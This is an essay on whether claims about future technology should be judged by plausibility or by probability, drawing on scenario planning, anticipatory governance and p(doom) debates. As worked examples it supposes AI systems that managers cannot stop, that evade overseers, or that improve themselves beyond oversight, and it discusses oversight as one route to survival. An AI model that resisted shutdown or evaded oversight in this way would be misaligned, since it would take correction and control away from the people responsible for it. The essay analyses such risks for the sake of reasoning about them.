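# Plausibility or Probability: How to Judge Claims About Future Technology

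## Two standards for judging claims about future technology

Plausibility and probability are two standards for judging claims about future technology. Judging by probability means asking how likely a claim is to come true, and the answer is usually a number. Judging by plausibility means asking only whether a future is worth taking seriously, without ranking it against other futures by likelihood. Forecasters and decision analysts mostly work with probability. Many scenario planners prefer plausibility, and so do scholars of anticipatory governance, a programme for steering new technologies while people can still change them. The disagreement is decades older than the current concern with AI. It matters for AI because many arguments about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, rest on events that nobody has yet observed.

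Forecasts tend to be judged by probability and scenarios by plausibility. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that can be checked later. A scenario describes one way the future could go and is not offered as a prediction. Planners usually write a small set of contrasting scenarios, as Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. They then ask how an organisation would fare in each. If the future matches none of the scenarios, the planners can fairly say that they never predicted anything, but this leaves it unclear how to tell a good scenario from a bad one.

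### The Collingridge dilemma

People base arguments on futures they have not observed because a technology becomes harder to control while they wait. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the classic statement of this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to say what to change, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge's example, as Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the automobile. In 1908, people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Those effects are now well known, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

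The dilemma is real but not absolute. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Regulators can work out the risks of a new factory process without fully understanding it if its dangers come from known pollutants. Collingridge regarded civilian nuclear power as the worst case, yet its safety record is far better than critics in the 1970s expected, partly because a few technically competent operators run the plants and engineers build in several layers of protection. Regulation has been less successful where the causal mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people and governments responded to the technology, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability.

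General-purpose AI fits that last description well. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI governance, treats AI as perhaps the clearest example of the dilemma, because the social risks of AI systems are hard to forecast until the systems are widely used.

Collingridge rejected Bayesian decision theory, which tells people to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes and choose the action with the best expected result. He thought people dealing with a young technology decide in ignorance and have no usable probabilities. Instead of relying on better prediction, he advised them to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep their options open. On this view, a system of many small production units is safer than one of a few very large units because it leaves more ways to change course, as Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and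 the dilemma of control*.

Croy objected that this advice needs the predictions that Collingridge had given up. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and how much to spend on it depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy argued that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. He concluded that predictive knowledge comes in degrees, and that most technologies lie somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. It is hard to see how Collingridge could avoid the objection that his advice needs predictions, because anyone who divides a budget between precautions has to judge what is likely, whether or not they put a number on it.

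### Anticipatory governance

Guston and Sarewitz (2002) took up the same problem in *Real-time technology assessment*, using nanotechnology as their example. They wanted social scientists to work alongside laboratory researchers from the start, and proposed four linked activities: studying similar past technologies, mapping current research, tracking public attitudes, and assessing possible effects together with members of the public.

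In an idealised case, assessors and a laboratory write a first scenario of a technology's effects. Researchers and lay people then discuss it and produce variants. The researchers go back to work, perhaps with different questions or applications in mind, and the assessors record whether events resemble one of the variants more than the original. Such a scenario is partly a tool for changing the outcome, so it may succeed without coming true.

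Guston and Sarewitz denied that good decisions about complex systems need accurate foreknowledge. They gave the example of hurricanes. Nobody can predict an individual storm far in advance, but building codes, land-use rules and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The example supports their claim less than it may seem to, because a sensible building code depends on knowing roughly how often hurricanes strike a given coast and how strong they get. Planners can do without a prediction of the particular storm, but they still rely on probabilities. Much of the later dispute depends on this distinction between predicting an event and knowing its probability. Guston and Sarewitz's own 2002 proposal kept forecasting and the questioning of experts among its methods.

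The same paper used the phrase "anticipatory governance" for something that the unpredictability of technology ruled out, but a few years later it had become the name of a programme. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) defined it as a capacity to "collectively imagine, critique, and thereby shape" the questions that new technologies raise, a definition Selin quotes in *Negotiating Plausibility*. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) described its three main activities. Foresight produces pictures of possible futures, engagement brings the public into discussion of them, and integration brings social and natural scientists together to work. Guston insisted that anticipating is different from predicting. The word comes from the Latin for taking possession beforehand, and the aim was to build a capacity to respond.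 Foresight would therefore offer several plausible futures for discussion rather than pursue a single predicted one.

Guston directed this work at a centre for nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University, which the US National Science Foundation funded. While writing scenes of future products for a project called NanoFutures, the centre's researchers noticed that they had no developed account of what "plausible" meant. They held an international workshop on the question in 2009, and Guston reported the early idea that plausibility might be "a fruitful complement or even alternative to probability". These are quite different proposals, and not everyone who uses the label "anticipatory governance" has chosen plausibility as an alternative. *Governing rapid technological change* describes approaches ranging from probability-based risk reduction to open-ended imagining with the public.

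### Probability and deep uncertainty

In this debate, "probability" can mean either a frequency or a subjective probability, and the two are often confused. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases, such as the share of houses that burn down in a year. New technologies seldom have enough similar cases to measure a frequency. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim. It does not require similar cases, so a person can assign one to an event that can happen only once.

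Subjective probabilities still have to obey rules. If a list of outcomes leaves nothing out, and no two of them can happen together, their probabilities must add up to 1. Another rule concerns conjunctions, that is, claims that two or more things will all happen. The probability that A and B both happen equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

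The second factor cannot exceed 1, so the conjunction can never be more probable than A alone or, by the same reasoning, B alone. Suppose a story about the future has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of about 33%. With ten such steps, the probability is about 11%. Scenarios are long conjunctions, so each detail a writer adds either lowers the probability of the whole or leaves it unchanged.

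Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. The economist John Maynard Keynes described something close to it in a 1937 passage that Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde quote in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and life expectancy was only slightly uncertain. He wrote that "we simply do not know" the interest rate twenty years ahead or when a new invention will become obsolete, and he saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability in these cases.

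A believer in subjective probability can answer that people can state a degree of belief even when they are ignorant. Derbyshire and colleagues reply with an example from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. A woman has to bet on two tennis matches. She knows both players in the first match well and expects it to be extremely close, but she knows nothing about the players in the second. She may give each player a 50% chance in both matches, yet many people would bet on the first and refuse the second. A single probability does not indicate how much evidence it is based on, but the difference does show in how she would revise it. A report of an injured wrist would barely change her estimate for the first match if she had already taken the players' condition into account, while almost any news about the second could move her far from 50%.

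### How scenario planning divided

Scenario planning began as an aid to military planning shortly after the Second World War. Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then applied it to public policy. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s and became its most famous user. Shell's planners avoided probabilities throughout the 1970s and 1980s because, they argued, assigning them requires a complete list of possible outcomes.

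Cross-impact analysis, a rival method, requires its users to assign probabilities to events and to estimate how each event would change the chances of the others. Suppose planners give a cheap new battery a 40% chance and a mostly electric car market a 50% chance, and believe the battery would raise the chance of the electric market to 80%. The probability of both is then 32%. The planners have also committed themselves, perhaps without noticing, to a 30% chance of an electric market if the battery fails, because no other figure is consistent with the three they gave. If 30% seems absurd to them, they have to revise at least one of those three figures.

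Scenario planners still disagree about whether to use probability. Derbyshire and colleagues count at least 23 approaches to scenario planning in the literature and name this as one of the main divisions among them. The most widely used approach, intuitive logics, leaves probability out. Global Business Network, a consultancy founded by former Shell employees, developed the method for managers with little time and shrinking strategy budgets, though Chermack and colleagues trace its roots to Kahn and to Pierre Wack, who worked on Shell's scenarios. Derbyshire and colleagues describe a version with eight steps and illustrate it with an invented mining company that supplies metals to makers of electric-car batteries.

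1. The planning group fixes a question and a time span: what will the company be worth in five years?
2. It lists driving forces, meaning anything that could affect the answer, such as electricity prices or the spread of charging stations.
3. It sorts related forces into clusters, works out what outcome each cluster leads to, and keeps the broadest and most critical clusters. One of them leads to the number of electric cars sold.
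4. For each remaining factor it chooses two outcomes that are "extreme yet still plausible". Car sales might be 20 million or 100 million, and the Bank of England's interest rate −2% or 15%.
5. It ranks the factors by how uncertain they are and selects the top two.
6. It crosses the two factors in a grid, which gives four combinations of extremes.
7. It notes the main features of the world in each cell.
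8. It writes a story for each cell, telling how that world came about.

The method relies on plausibility in the fourth step but gives no instructions for applying it. A group that accepts an interest rate of 15% and rejects one of 25% may have judged 25% too unlikely, inconsistent with how central banks behave, or merely too strange for the board to accept. The choice also affects later steps. Derbyshire and colleagues point out that a group unsure of its extremes may simply set them further apart, and so account for some of its uncertainty before the fifth step, where it is supposed to compare the factors by their uncertainty. The sixth step then combines the extremes of two factors. If each extreme had a 5% chance and the factors were independent, a corner of the grid would have a chance of one in 400. Users of intuitive logics are not required to calculate that figure, and they would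 say that the corners are there to stretch their thinking.

Whether people are right to judge claims by plausibility without probability depends partly on what "plausible" means. *Understanding "plausibility"* reports that scholars of emerging technologies treat plausibility as a necessary test for scenarios but don't agree on what it means or how to apply it. The answer also depends on who decides, since a planning group, a panel of scientists and the public may disagree about which claims are plausible. Finally, it depends on how leaving out probability helps or harms people's reasoning and decisions.

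## What "plausible" means: conceptual analyses

One of the earliest English meanings of "plausibility", dating from 1558, was a disposition to approve. Eidinow and Ramirez, in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, describe how its meaning then diverged from that of "probability". From the late seventeenth century, scholars gradually turned probability into something they could calculate, while "plausible" still meant seemingly believable. The two meanings came closer again when followers of Thomas Bayes began to use probability for degrees of belief. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, surveyed the same history and urged scenario planners to stop treating the words as an either/or choice. That advice is hard to follow without knowing what each word means, and plausibility, unlike probability, has no agreed rules.

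People who write about the future use "plausible" in four main senses. They may mean that a future is at least modestly likely, consistent with present knowledge, coherent as a story, or accepted by a relevant group. They seldom say which sense they mean, and several published definitions mix two or three.

### Nordmann's ladder

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology at Darmstadt, tried to give "plausible" one definite place among related terms. He began with cases that ought to be easy. If something has happened before, it seems plausible that it will happen again. But suppose a prison is about to release a convicted child molester after fifteen years of confinement and psychological treatment. The treatment may have changed him so much that his record no longer bears on what he will do. Nordmann also noticed that "plausible" blurs the important distinction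 between believing that something can happen and believing that it will, because it is hard to say how "it plausibly can" differs from "it plausibly will".

His working definition of "plausible" is "seriously possible", meaning possible and worth attention. He then places the term in a series that runs from the merely conceivable to the real.

| Rung | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | It involves no contradiction in thought | A perpetual motion machine passes; a circle with corners fails |
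| Physically possible | It breaks no law of nature | A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan passes; perpetual motion fails |
| Technically possible | It fits conditions on Earth and human abilities | An economy running on hydrogen passes; the mountain of gold fails |
| Feasible | It does not defeat its own purpose, and it fits the infrastructure, time, money, law and social attitudes of a given world | The hydrogen economy fails for as long as making hydrogen takes more energy than the hydrogen yields |
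| Plausible | People can imagine it fairly easily and would not be terribly surprised if it happened | Horse-drawn public buses are feasible, since cities once ran them, but fail today |
| More or less probable | It is plausible, and someone can give it a probability, high or low | A possible harm whose likelihood risk assessors set out to estimate |
| Probable | Its probability is high enough to call it likely | A substantial risk that justifies preventive measures |
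| Actually real | It is or was the case | The world as it is, including events that once seemed implausible |

The tests up to feasibility check the proposal for contradictions with logic, then natural law, then human abilities, then the limits of a particular society. The test for plausibility is instead whether people can form an intelligible picture of it happening. Experience of how often things happen matters only for judging whether the proposal is probable.

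The ladder helps readers spot arguments that skip rungs. Nordmann criticizes the attitude that what can be done will be done, which jumps from technical possibility almost to certainty and ignores money, law and public acceptance. He also thinks experts should accept the burden of proof when they treat a scheme as plausible. A team that studies the risks of reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, for example, has already treated the scheme as plausible, whether or not its report says so.

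Plausibility comes before probability on the ladder because people have to take a possibility seriously before they estimate how likely it is. A plausible future can still be improbable. Risk assessors, for example, estimate the chance of only those harms they consider credible, and sometimes find that the chance is too low to count as a risk.

It is less clear that the first judgement is free of likelihood. Being unsurprised by an event seems close to having thought it fairly likely. The two are not identical, since any particular ticket in a large lottery is very unlikely to win, yet nobody is astonished when one does. But when planners drop a future because it would astonish them, they seem to be relying on a rough sense that it is unlikely. Nordmann himself lists likelihood as one of three ingredients of a "serious" possibility, along with consequence and concern. The ladder shows convincingly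 that people make a rough judgement before a numerical one, but not that the rough judgement is about something other than likelihood.

Nordmann denies that the three ingredients can be multiplied together. Risk assessors commonly multiply probability by impact, so that a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as a 1-in-10 chance of 100. His counterexample is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroys the Earth. He grants that this is possible, but argues that the size of the disaster does not make up for its tiny probability. He says the claim remains "simply implausible" and unworthy of sustained discussion.

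This position rules out the bad argument that any fanciful story deserves attention if the disaster it describes is big enough. But it requires a threshold for credibility, and Nordmann does not supply one. The collider is also an awkward example for him, because physicists examined the black-hole worry in detail before the machine started, and their work is a large part of why people can now dismiss it.

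### Plausibility squared

People can apply the ladder to any world with settled rules, including an invented one. Readers of a science fiction novel will accept a starship but still complain if the captain acts without a motive. They judge what is plausible inside the story, not whether its world will ever exist.

The world of a future scenario is supposed to grow out of ours, so we have to judge both how plausible an event is within that world and how plausible it is that our world will turn into that one. Nordmann calls this plausibility squared. It arises only when the future differs from the present in some important way. A claim about how much the world's population will grow in the next twelve months doesn't raise this problem, because it is still about the present world, extended a little in time.

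The two judgements can differ. In a world where machines read minds, it is quite plausible that the police arrest people before they commit crimes, but that world is implausible. A world suffering a climate catastrophe is plausible enough, but Nordmann found it extremely implausible that people in it would hang huge mirrors between the Earth and the sun. He knew of no index that would combine the two judgements, so he advised writers to state their assumptions openly or to avoid such claims.

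The multiplication rule for conjunctions would combine the two probabilities, so the logical part of the problem is solvable if someone can supply credible estimates of both. Nordmann raises another difficulty that the rule does not address. People's expectations and values will have changed by the time the future world arrives. People today cannot judge that world from the later point of view, and if they judge it by today's values, they impose those values on later generations.

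In the claim "once AI does most AI research, it is plausible that people lose control of it", the word "once" makes a condition sound settled. Nordmann's example is a cure for many genetic diseases "once" scientists can control RNA with atomic precision. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will come to do most AI research, and a 5% chance that people lose control of it if it does. Ben reverses the two numbers, so both put the chance of the whole at 4.5%. Yet Ben would readily call the claim plausible and Ana might not, because as worded the claim is only about what happens if the condition is met. Their priorities would also differ, since Ana would expect AI-run research to arrive and would look for ways to keep it safe, while Ben would first want to know whether it is coming.

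Nordmann thinks no foresight method can settle such claims as they stand. He proposes two ways of rewriting them so that they no longer refer to the future.

The first is to treat the future world as an imaginary alternative. The AI claim then becomes a question about whether people would keep control in an imagined world where AI does most AI research. Anyone can discuss what safeguards such a world would need, whether they would want to live in it, and whether today's laboratories should work towards it, without taking a view on whether or when it will exist. But treating the world as imaginary also removes any reason to hurry.

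The second is to treat the condition as a direct extension of what is already happening. The claim becomes "it is plausible that people lose control of AI systems that do AI research". Evidence available now is relevant to this claim, including how much of the research AI systems do, how closely people check the results, and whether any system has evaded its overseers. How much of the original claim the new version keeps depends on the state of the field, and changes as AI takes over more of the work. But the new version drops the word "most", and the worry may depend on that word. If people would lose control only after research had become too fast for them to follow, evidence about slower, partly supervised systems would not settle whether the original claim is plausible.

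Nordmann says the first rewriting is always available, but many claims would not survive the second, "and perhaps none should". He adds that advisers can diagnose what is wrong now, compare alternative arrangements, and choose one to work towards, all without relying on likely futures. This is reasonable advice for deciding what kind of world to aim at. It helps less with accidents, where Croy's objection to Collingridge about the cost of precautions applies again.

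### Rival definitions

Other definitions put more weight on one or two of the four senses. The most determined attempt to reduce them all to likelihood comes from law. Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, found twelve meanings of the word in writing about legal evidence and defined each in terms of probability. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. One common meaning is that H is clearly more likely than zero but less likely than not:

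0.5 > P(H given E) ≫ 0

This is close to "at least modestly likely". Another is that H would lead us to expect the evidence:

P(E given H) ≈ 1

These can differ a great deal. Suppose someone has killed a woman, and the police find her husband's DNA on her clothes. They would expect to find it there whether he or somebody else killed her. Both explanations are plausible in the second sense, but they cannot both be more likely than not. Some scholars have taken this as a sign that plausibility is something other than probability. Dahlman answers that they have confused two different probabilities.

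His reduction works well in court, where one account of the past is true and the evidence bears on it. It is less complete for scenarios, because calling a scenario plausible can also mean that the story is coherent or that a group accepts it, and neither is the same as the probability of the event.

In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) reviewed the definitions that risk analysts use and concluded that plausibility combines how likely something is with how good the knowledge behind that judgement is. They recommend stating the two separately. An analyst would give an imprecise probability, meaning a range such as 5% to 20%, and then say whether the supporting knowledge is strong or weak. The woman betting on two tennis matches could then give the same odds for both and report strong knowledge of only one. This proposal gives people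 who distrust exact numbers much of what they want, because they can use a range, but they must still state a likelihood. In *Contributions to Risk Analysis*, Glette-Iversen (2024) acknowledges that many people choose the word "plausible" to avoid precision, and argues that using it prudently requires some precision about both likelihood and the strength of knowledge.

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) defines a scenario as sufficiently plausible when there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". The word "sufficiently" makes plausibility a matter of degree. The paper proposes a set of indications for judging this and tries them on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. A related 2014 paper by Wiek and Iwaniec, which Glessmer (2026) summarises, mentions real examples, theory and pilot projects as the kinds of support that make a vision of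 the future plausible. A planner could check which of these each part of a scenario has.

This test requires that something already known support a possible future, which is much stricter than requiring only that nothing known rule it out. The difference matters most for new technology, where the weaker test accepts nearly everything and the stricter one may exclude anything without a precedent.

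Urueña's *Understanding "plausibility"* distinguishes two roles of plausibility. In its limiting role, planners use it to decide which scenarios to discard. In its enabling role, they use it to open up discussion. When somebody calls a scenario implausible, the others can ask why and bring out unstated assumptions. A scenario that most people reject may be as useful for this as one they accept. Urueña also holds that the plausible "subsumes" the probable, meaning that every probable future is plausible and some improbable ones are too. Nordmann's ladder has the same arrangement. Urueña sees this as an advantage because planners who work with plausibility can consider a wider range of futures.

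Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, doubt that the range is wider in practice, because people judge plausibility by comparing a story with what they already know. This ties them to past experience much as probability does. The researchers describe surprise as nearly the inverse of plausibility, which agrees with Nordmann's test. If they are right, the instruction in intuitive logics to choose "extreme yet still plausible" outcomes is awkward, because managers who follow it prepare for surprises by choosing outcomes that would not surprise them very much.

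Eidinow and Ramirez argue that much of a story's plausibility comes from its aesthetic form, meaning whether it "feels right" to people with a shared culture. Their first example comes from the Greek historian Herodotus. When the Persian king Xerxes invaded, the Athenians consulted the oracle at Delphi, which told them to flee because their city would burn. When they asked again, it gave them a riddle about trusting in "wooden walls" and about death at Salamis. Professional interpreters took the walls to be the Athenian fleet and predicted its defeat. The general Themistocles said the Persians would lose. Most Athenians preferred his reading, fought at sea and won. Eidinow and Ramirez think they chose it because it let them act bravely, which fit how they saw themselves.

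The second case is Miami Beach. Scientists warned that the rising sea would come up through the porous limestone under the city, and that a four-foot rise would flood most of it. Leading Florida politicians denied the danger, and developers kept building. On the aesthetic account, the scientists' story was too ugly and too remote to seem plausible to a community that pictured its future as sunshine and growth.

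Neither case does much to establish that a story's form makes it plausible. The first oracle was ugly, yet by Eidinow and Ramirez's own account the Athenians found it "all-too plausible"; the envoys did not want to carry it home because it was bad news. In Miami, a developer could believe the scientists and still expect to sell the flats before the water arrived. The cases show only that people may prefer a story, or act on it, for reasons other than its likelihood.

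Eidinow and Ramirez also describe how planners build a plausible story in conversation. One person tells a first version, a second asks how it could happen, and the first revises it until both are satisfied and can take it to a third person. This process can remove mistakes. But if the storyteller answers each objection by adding an explanation, the story becomes easier to believe while its probability stays the same or falls, because each added explanation must also be true.

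Fischer and Dannenberg (2021), in *The social construction of futures*, treat acceptance by a group as central to plausibility. They define plausibility as jointly constructed coherence with prior knowledge, and hold that it rests on the dominant view of the present. *How Plausibility Shapes the Futures We Can Imagine*, a set of reading notes on their paper, quotes their claim that judgements of plausibility "precede and prefigure" judgements of probability, possibility and desirability. If a future seems senseless to a group, nobody asks how likely it is.

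Nordmann, by contrast, puts possibility first and plausibility well after it. The two accounts are compatible if his ladder gives the logical order of the tests and theirs gives the order in which people's attention works. Fischer and Dannenberg go further and suggest examining any picture of the future by asking who appears in it, who is missing, which causes it assumes and what knowledge it takes for granted. Plausibility then becomes something to investigate, and a group's approval no longer counts as a sign of quality.

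Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016), who study how people learn about science, describe a "plausibility gap" between what scientists and laypeople find plausible on subjects such as climate change. If plausibility were only acceptance by a group, neither group could be mistaken about what is plausible. But most people who call a scenario plausible seem to be making a claim about the world as well as about what their colleagues accept.

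### One scenario, four verdicts

Suppose a workshop writes this scenario. By 2032, AI systems do most of the research at a leading AI company. The staff can no longer follow the work. The company carries on because a rival is close behind. When managers try to stop the research, they find that they cannot. If a reader gives each of these four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 6% chance.

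| Sense of "plausible" | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At least modestly likely | Is its probability above some threshold, say one in ten? | It fails, at about 6% |
| Consistent with present knowledge | Does anything known rule it out? | It passes; on the stricter test of Wiek and colleagues, each step would need evidence of its own |
| Coherent as a story | Does each step give a reason for the next? | It passes, helped by the rival |
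| Accepted by a relevant group | Do the people in question take it seriously? | It may pass among safety researchers and fail with the company's board |

The verdicts also change for different reasons. Removing the rival from the story would make it less convincing, because the company would have no obvious motive for carrying on, but could not make it less probable. A demonstration that managers can reliably shut such systems down would lower the story's probability but not its coherence. New board members might change the last verdict without any new evidence about AI.

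Four people could therefore sign a report calling this scenario plausible and mean four different things. Dahlman calls this pseudo-agreement, a term borrowed from the philosopher Arne Naess. It does little harm if the workshop is only meant to rehearse an emergency, because a coherent story that nothing rules out is enough for that. But a company deciding how much to spend on shutdown controls needs to know how likely the scenario is, and a scenario with a 6% chance and one with a 0.006% chance can pass the other three tests equally well.

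## Arguments for setting probability aside, and the replies

There are six main arguments against estimating how likely a scenario is, though planners who leave probability out know that a company with a budget to divide will ask for an estimate. Two are that nobody can make a sound estimate, three are that making one does harm, and the last is that a government cannot justify restrictions to its citizens with such uncertain numbers. Most of these arguments come from business planning and technology policy. The fullest version of the case about AI is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It deals with the probability that AI will cause human extinction, which people in the field often call p(doom).

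### The list of outcomes is never complete

Shell's planners objected to probabilities because dividing 100% among three futures implies that nothing else can happen. The history of technology gives this objection some force. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, recalls that engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of flooded mines, and that Bell Laboratories at first saw no point in patenting the laser because it had no obvious use in telephones. A list of the laser's likely effects written then would probably have left out most of the important ones.

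The usual reply is to add a category for everything else and give it a probability too. Many questions, such as "Will this happen by 2040?", have only two answers and do not need the extra category. But adding the category does not determine its probability, and a recent exchange among philosophers shows how much can depend on that number.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity over the next few thousand years, counting near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction. They asked how people might survive, and found four main ways:

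- **Technical plateau (T):** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau (C):** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment (A):** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight (O):** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Destruction (D) requires all four to fail. Its probability is therefore the product of four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have already failed:

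P(D) = P(not T) × P(not C given not T) × P(not A given not T or C) × P(not O given not T, C or A)

The result varies enormously with the inputs.

| Outlook | Chance that T, C, A and O succeed | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% each | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% each | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% each | about 66% |

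The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each of the four failures, and so by a factor of 6,561 for all four together. Cappelen and colleagues still use the method to conclude that someone who gives the two plateaus an 80% chance between them must give alignment and oversight at least a 75% chance between them to keep the risk of destruction to 5%. They think the evidence does not justify that much confidence.

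Leonard Dung objected in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. Suppose many superhuman AI systems exist and each stops the others from taking over. People then survive even though AI has not reached a plateau, most systems are not aligned, and no person oversees them. An estimate that overlooks this possibility overstates the chance of destruction. Dung also argued that adding a catch-all fifth story would not help, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios defined only as those nobody has considered.

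Dung proposed using incomplete lists to set bounds on the probability of destruction. An estimate based on a list of ways to survive will be too high if the list leaves some out, while one based on a list of ways to be destroyed will be too low. Together the two estimates give a range, and if the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of them must be wrong. This only works when people judge the listed scenarios well. If they are too confident that alignment will work, for example, their upper bound could fall below the true probability.

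In their responses to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that their method gives an upper bound and were happy to add a fifth story about competing AI systems, but they doubted that the bound was much too high. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. A host can list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, and get a fairly reliable estimate even though the list is incomplete. But this works because people have a lot of experience of parties. Nobody has comparable experience of surviving extremely powerful AI, so the analogy assumes the knowledge that is in dispute.

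Grossi tried assigning a probability to the catch-all. If each of the four stories has a 50% chance of success, the risk of destruction is 6.25%, and a catch-all story with a 50% chance halves it to 3.125%. If the catch-all instead contains four stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concluded that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range. The example seems to me to count more against the rule of assigning 50% to anything one knows nothing about than against probability itself. Under that rule, the calculated risk of extinction falls each time someone thinks of another possible rescue.

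Planners could do better by checking how often similar earlier lists left out what actually happened, though the answer would be rough.

The argument therefore counts against giving a precise probability for an open-ended future, but not against comparing the futures on the list. Someone who thinks alignment is twice as likely to succeed as a worldwide ban can say so without knowing what the list leaves out. Some formal theories also use degrees of belief that do not have to add up to 1.

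### Nothing like it has happened before

An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash because it has records of many similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates inductive, and the group of similar past cases is called the reference class. They grant that choosing the class always takes some intuition. The insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records it uses. No country had ever left the euro, so choosing a class for Greece's possible exit was harder, but forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from these cases about the main unknowns, whether people will build superintelligent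 AI and whether they will lose control of it.

A reliable theory can make up for missing records. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of estimate deductive, and say it works for asteroids because the system is purely physical. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but their assumptions are much less certain, and the result does not help predict whether people would stay in control.

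Believers in subjective probability reply that a person can have a degree of belief without records or a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that giving a probability to a unique event is fine in principle. They object that such a number is only a guess unless something supports it, and that the guesses vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower estimates from skilled general forecasters.

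A good track record does not by itself justify trusting an estimate that the forecaster cannot explain. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case they say 1%. They calculate that reliably showing the first to be better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

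Those figures are so large mainly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and because most of the questions are not about rare events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. So people can, in principle, detect when forecasters exaggerate small risks. It is much less clear that skill at judging a thousand other rare events would carry over to AI.

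*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the more practical reply that risk managers often have to extract rough and contested probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, for example, had no large statistical trials to rely on. They did have more evidence than anyone has about extinction by AI, since they had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and knew that cold made the rubber less flexible. But the choice is just as unavoidable with AI, because a government that waits for a reference class has decided to leave AI alone in the meantime.

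The lack of precedent is a good reason to treat a probability as tentative and to explain its basis, as with the tennis match between two unknown players. But it does not make a judgement without a number any better founded.

### Forecasts change what they describe

Forecasts about technology, unlike forecasts of hurricanes, can affect what happens, because laboratories, investors and governments respond to them. If officials announce that a rival state will very probably build some weapon, they may start a race that makes the forecast come true. A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts and then look like a mistake. Another worry is political: once experts have said that a technology is coming, people may stop debating whether to build it and discuss only how to adapt.

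In *If and Then* (2007), an essay about the ethics of nanotechnology, Nordmann makes the same complaint about the word "if" as he did about "once". A writer supposes that machines could one day read thoughts, then insists in the next clause that society must decide now how to protect mental privacy. Stating a probability would help, because a reader who knows that the condition has a 2% chance of being met is less likely to forget that it is a condition.

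Grossi describes how a response to a risk can increase it. After the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, funding for nuclear research dried up, so engineers were arguably slower to develop safer reactors, and people kept using older ones. Something similar could happen if an AI accident led governments to attempt a ban. Research would slow, but a powerful system might still emerge, mostly by improving itself, after methods of overseeing it had fallen behind. The chance that oversight succeeds would depend on whether governments had attempted a ban, which a single figure for the risk does not show.

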